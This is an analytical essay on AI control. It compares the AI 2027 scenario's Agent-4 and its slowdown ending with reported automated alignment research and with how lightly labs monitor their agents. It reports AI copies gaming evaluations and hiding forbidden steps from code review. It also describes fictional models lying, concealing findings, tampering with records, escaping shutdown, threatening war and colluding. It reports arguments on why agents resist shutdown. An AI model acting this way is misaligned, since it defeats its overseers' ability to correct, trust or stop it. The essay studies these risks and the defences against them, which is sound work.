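The clearest public example of AI copies doing research as a group comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models.

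Four copies first surveyed the existing research. Five others then worked in parallel on one type of failure for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, wrote a short paper about it, trained the small model for about half an hour and submitted it to a separate evaluator. The results went to a forum and a leaderboard, where the other copies could read them and reuse the code. Each copy began every round in a new session, with a memory file of what it had already tried.

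The methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains carried over to a test the copies had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. On all seven failures the humans addressed, the copies' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. But the humans had one attempt each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the copies' method was the best of roughly 150. The comparison is better evidence that copies can keep trying at low cost than that they have better research judgment. A copy costs about $4 an hour, and the human researchers received $150.

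Giving the copies a human starting idea did not improve their results, which suggests they can manage without much guidance on problems like these. People had still chosen the problems and built the tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that much alignment research has no reliable test, so AI agents doing this research could produce convincing work with serious errors that nobody notices, even if none of them were scheming. In AI 2027, Agent-3's attempt to align Agent-4 fails in much the same way.

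Copies of Opus 4.8 also reviewed each other's code before it ran, and rejected methods that used forbidden data or whose code did not match the paper. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, or about 38, not counting any that went undetected. Some copies resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck, and some hid a forbidden step to get past the review. In most of the known cases, the copies were trying to raise their score on the task at hand, and nothing in them suggests a plan shared by the group.

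### Compared with OpenBrain in June 2027

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has 250,000 copies of Agent-3 in June 2027. OpenAI's October figure works out at about 46 hours (5.7 × 8) of agent running time per researcher per day, equivalent to nearly two AI agents working around the clock. At that rate, 1,000 researchers would have about 1,900 agents. OpenBrain would have about 130 times as many, probably working much faster. Anthropic used still fewer agents for alignment research, with five on each problem and up to 12 in larger, week-long runs.

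The difference in autonomy is smaller but still large. Agent-3's copies mostly work without people. OpenAI's September report found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up very little of the AI agents' output. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI more closely resembles OpenBrain in January 2027, when every researcher in effect manages a small AI team. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers already had at least four AI agents running at once at their daily peak. The scenario is therefore roughly on schedule in this respect, but nobody has yet gone from small teams to a self-managing corporation, a step that takes only five months in the story.

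The five AI copies that do alignment research at Anthropic share papers, code, scores and written notes, all of which a person can read, unlike Agent-3's memory banks. Each paper is final before the results arrive, so a copy can't invent a reason for its success afterwards. The copies can build on each other's work using these records, which weakens the case that a productive AI team needs neuralese. But five copies produce far less to read than 250,000, and a much larger group might find written notes too slow.

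The real teams also have very little management of their own and nothing like Agent-3's chain of command. Anthropic's AI alignment researchers have no boss, though the leaderboard serves some of the same purpose by showing which methods are worth copying. OpenAI's agents can start subagents, but a person normally begins the work and judges the result.

However, people already supervise the AI workforce only lightly. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Anthropic's AI agents made more than a billion decisions in August and that a live monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. It sends about 50 of them to people, so what Anthropic's staff learn about the agents depends heavily on which 50 the software chooses.

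## Whether the owners can divide the copies and regain control

If OpenBrain distrusts its whole AI workforce, it can read a sample of transcripts, but because it controls the servers, it can also cut the copies off from each other, stop them, or restart them from an earlier state. It does all three in the slowdown ending. Some of these steps resemble an ordinary internal investigation, while others have no equivalent in a human company.

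### The memory lock

The Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory bank, so half a million copies have to write to each other in English on Slack. The AI Futures Project writes that individual copies may still be misaligned but can no longer coordinate easily. The lock affects only communication between copies, and each copy presumably still thinks in neuralese.

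The lock hurts Agent-4 mainly because Agent-4 has already told OpenBrain many lies. Copies that could once look up the agreed story now have to invent the next part on their own.

OpenBrain needs other AIs to exploit this. If each of the 500,000 copies sends 1,000 words a day, they produce 500 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so OpenBrain would need more than 4,000 full-time readers. It uses weaker models instead, which are fast enough to read everything. The alignment team finds the lies and uses them to train a lie detector. Checking these messages suits a weak overseer much better than its job in the race ending, since noticing that two English messages conflict takes less skill than judging a plan in neuralese.

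All this assumes that the copies were already working together. A reader of an early draft, commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's roundup of reactions to the scenario, expected the human staff to spend much of their time looking for clusters of Agent-4 copies that had drifted into strange projects. The reader also expected some copies to distort their statistics and others to knowingly cover it up. In that case the lock could make matters worse, because it would cut the stray clusters off from copies that might correct them.

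### Questioning the same worker twice

OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which quintuples its expertise. The enlarged team isolates frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and asks each the same questions about its research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The versions cannot communicate, but they all choose the same simple defence, claiming that the techniques are too complicated for humans to understand. The researchers know the subject, and when they keep asking about details, the versions start to contradict each other.

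Both results are plausible for copies with the same weights. They can all think of the most obvious excuse, but a detailed false story contains many arbitrary choices, such as invented figures, where no option is more obvious than another. Suppose two isolated versions invent the same answer 90% of the time. If the questions are independent, the chance that they get through 20 without a contradiction is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they match 99% of the time, the chance is 82%, but the researchers can ask as many questions as they like, and over 200 questions it falls to 13%.

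But a contradiction doesn't prove that anyone lied. At 50 times human speed, a version frozen a week ago has almost a year less experience than the current one, and may honestly have held a different view. If honest versions disagree on 2% of questions, about a third of pairs will contradict each other at least once in 20 questions. So the researchers would have to check whether the versions disagree more often about suspicious subjects than about harmless ones.

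In the story, the answers and the lie detector together show that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability and hidden its findings so it could use them to make the next model loyal to itself. OpenBrain finally has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, and it restarts Agent-3 and other older models to continue the work.

### What only an owner of software can do

| Step | Human employer | Owner of software |
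|---|---|---|
| Cut off shared files and private messages | Can do this at work, but staff can meet elsewhere | Can cut every channel it knows about |
| Bring in outside investigators | Can do this | Can do this |
| Question workers separately | Can do this, but they remember the first interview at the second | Can restart a copy that remembers no earlier interview |
| Question a worker as they were two weeks ago | Cannot do this | Can do this with a saved version |
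| Pause everyone | Can send people home, where they still think and talk | Can stop all activity in the copies it controls |
| Bring back the previous workforce | Can rarely do this | Can restart an older model from its stored weights |

OpenBrain isolates its frozen versions for the same reason that police separate suspects. But a suspect learns from one interview what the detectives are interested in and can prepare for the next, whereas investigators can ask the same saved version of Agent-4 a hundred different questions and it will answer each with no memory of the others.

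Saving the versions would take little storage for a company with OpenBrain's data centres. Even if Agent-4's weights were ten times the size of Agent-2's three-terabyte file, a year of weekly versions would take 52 × 30 = 1,560 terabytes. OpenBrain would also have to save the memories each version was using.

Rewinding is more useful for getting witnesses than for getting better workers. Agent-4's aims come from its training, so the version from two weeks ago is probably as misaligned as today's. To get a workforce it trusts more, OpenBrain has to go back to an earlier model, such as Agent-3, and give up much of Agent-4's ability. Human employers occasionally do something similar. In August 1981, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. Supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers kept a reduced flight schedule running, but the government needed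 years to rebuild the workforce. OpenBrain can restart Agent-3 far more quickly.

The copies may have reason to resist even though none of them minds being shut down. Thornley (2025), who applies decision theory to the design of AI agents, cites two theorems showing that, under innocuous-seeming conditions, an agent will rarely lack a preference about when it is shut down. For example, a copy that is indifferent between stopping now and working for another hour will prefer the extra hour once that hour promises a slightly better result. A copy of Agent-4 can therefore be unafraid of its own end and still want to prevent a shutdown that would harm the collective. OpenBrain can infer little from the copy's calm during routine shutdowns about how it would respond to an order to end Agent-4 altogether.

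Thornley wants to train agents that stay neutral about when they are shut down. If this worked, every exact copy would be neutral too. A successor with different weights might not be, so OpenBrain would have to repeat and check the training for each new model.

### Why Agent-4 lets it happen

The weakest part of the slowdown ending is that Agent-4 does nothing to stop any of this. Copies of Agent-4 watch OpenBrain's network for threats, and they know the techniques researchers use to detect misalignment. A commenter in an online discussion of the scenario argued that Agent-4 would therefore have known it had been caught, and asked why it let the company lock its memory.

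One of the scenario's authors replied that he had considered this objection and decided not to change the story. He argued that Agent-4 might be superb at AI research but much less good at company politics, that the committee might decide out of Agent-4's sight and act before it could react, and that moving against OpenBrain earlier would have been very risky. He added that if Agent-4 could have talked its way out of trouble, the result would be roughly the race ending, so the objection is a reason to think the slowdown ending less likely.

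The commenter answered that doing nothing was also risky for Agent-4 if there was a significant chance of the slowdown. He also doubted that OpenBrain could plan, write and test a memory lock without alerting the AI responsible for its security. The author called the objection "the best we've received so far" and said that nobody in the team's wargames had played Agent-4 as preparing in this way, perhaps through lack of imagination.

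A human company that suspected its own head of security would have the same difficulty. It would normally hire outsiders who reported directly to the board and keep the suspect away from the investigation. OpenBrain hires outsiders to study Agent-4, but AI 2027 doesn't describe an independent team that could carry out the lock. Such a team might succeed, but OpenBrain would need to have it in place before the company had any reason to distrust Agent-4. OpenBrain has instead given that job to Agent-4.

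Kokotajlo has since accepted that the ending is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", when he thinks it would probably find some way to fight back. He says this in his comments on the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario in which Agent-4 does resist.

The slowdown ending is better read as an account of how the owners could regain control than as a forecast that they would. The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, according to what seemed most plausible, and then asked what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. In a footnote, the team says the slowdown ending was harder to write because they were aiming for a good outcome from a difficult situation. They also think it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4's scheming.

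Real developers have been more optimistic about less capable systems. In its 2025 plan for early human-level AI, Anthropic expected that better audits, adversarial tests and monitoring could almost entirely remove the risk of unwittingly putting misaligned AI agents in a position to cause severe harm. That plan concerned agents about as capable as human experts, and Agent-4 is well above that level.

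### A new workforce that humans cannot follow

Dividing the copies gives OpenBrain evidence, but OpenBrain regains control by replacing them. Its next model, Safer-1, has to think in English, and OpenBrain avoids training those thoughts to look nice. Safer-1 is still misaligned because it shares most of Agent-4's training, but any substantial plotting would show up in its reasoning, so humans can use it fairly safely. Researchers then try different training methods on it, read its thoughts to see which parts of the Spec it adopted, and use what they learn to build Safer-2, which is readable and aligned.

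Humans can read the models' thinking for only a short time. They can't follow Safer-3's thinking, although Safer-2 can. By April 2028, almost half a million copies of a superhuman model, Safer-4, are working at 40 times human speed. The AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe, and the human researchers can't keep up.

OpenBrain's owners then have only formal control of their workforce, as they did with Agent-4. The outcome is better because the copies now have the goals set out in the Spec, which depends on Safer-2's training having worked and on each later model having passed on its goals correctly. AI 2027 acknowledges that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and does not recommend it as a plan.

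It also matters which humans regain control. Some of OpenBrain's new leaders fantasise about using the AIs to take over the world. The committee responds by requiring its full approval for any change to the Spec and letting every member read the logs of every conversation with the models. A company board might adopt similar rules to stop one director from giving the staff secret orders. The rules work better with these models than they would with Agent-4, because readable thoughts make it harder to hide a model's loyalty to one person or to itself.

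### The cost of stopping when rivals are close

With Safer-1, OpenBrain makes 20 months of ordinary AI research progress each month, down from 70 with Agent-4. By December DeepCent has caught up. The President has meanwhile used emergency powers to shut down the projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50% and lets it pull ahead again.

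An owner without such help might keep a suspect model running. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, describes a mathematical model of rival firms that can stop or keep racing towards a disaster, depending on how much they trust each other. With low trust, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing course alone. With intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. OpenBrain's power to switch off its copies is of little use when trust is low, because it expects its rivals to continue.

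The real race may be closer than the one in AI 2027. In a discussion of the critique *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a participant in the scenario team's wargames said the race had turned out to be closer than he had realised. He still thought it reasonable to expect one company to gain a lead of a couple of months within a few years.

### Rival AIs as inspectors

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario gives OpenBrain two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. Its main author, who signs as Steven, also changed Agent-4's behaviour so that it foresees that OpenBrain may shut it down and makes sure it can survive elsewhere. By the time OpenBrain locks the memory bank, a Chinese company is already running copies of Agent-4 without OpenBrain's knowledge.

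The President orders that Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other, much as a client who doubts one contractor can hire another to inspect the work. Officials isolate the copies used for testing from the rest of each collective and give them both models' memory banks and records. In a week, the copies devise and run hundreds of tests that would take human researchers months. Elara-3, which is aligned, becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and draws attention to anything suspicious about Elara-3, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The President still judges Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

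The inspection therefore helps, even though one inspector is dishonest and the humans can't follow the argument. It works partly because Elara-3's account is true, and false accounts, as Steven points out, have inconsistencies that reality doesn't. But the shutdown stops only the copies that OpenBrain runs, and Agent-4 continues elsewhere.

More companies also mean more chances of both success and failure. If each of three companies has an independent 30% chance of aligning its model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Companies that use similar methods would probably succeed or fail together more often than these figures assume. Humans also have to work out which model to believe.

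### Rival AIs as bargaining partners

Agent-4's first ally is China's leading model, Deep-1. Steven likens their alliance to a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both models working throughout the Chinese company. Neither trusts the other. Each would prefer to cooperate while that is useful and then seize power alone, but neither is ever strong enough. Deep-1, later renamed Deep-2, helps persuade Chinese experts to doubt the American test results, so it fails as an inspector when China needs one.

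The two models later gain influence over other countries' weapons and threaten a war. They put their chance of taking over at only 10%, yet they negotiate a deal with Elara-3 that gives them 75% of the resources in space and leaves 25% for the United States and its allies. If all of space is worth 100, fighting is worth about 10 to the two misaligned models and 90 to Elara-3's side, before counting the damage. Elara-3 should accept 25 only if avoiding the war is worth at least 65. That might be reasonable, since it cares about the people who would die and is unwilling to risk losing everything. But the misaligned models would have gained from any share above 10, and they get far more because they mind the destruction less.

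Competing contractors can collude too, for example by fixing prices. But courts can punish contractors, who can't normally threaten to destroy the client's house or divide up the client's property. To enforce their own deal, the models design a new AI, Consensus-1, which will run on most of the world's AI chips. Steven first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and then one in which it enforced a treaty that upheld the interests of many nations, but both versions had problems. The final version closely resembles the original slowdown ending, and Steven doesn't know whether the resemblance reflects a lack of imagination or something real about the situation.

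Rivalry protects people only if at least one strong model is loyal to them. Kokotajlo made this point in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, objecting to the proposal that individuals should run AI systems explicitly loyal to themselves. He replied that in the race ending, humanity never works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

The original slowdown ending includes a similar bargain. In July 2028, DeepCent's misaligned model secretly tells Safer-4 that it will betray China in return for a share of space. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent's model tells its own government only about a peace treaty. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the government's attempts to suppress mass protests, and help to overthrow it.
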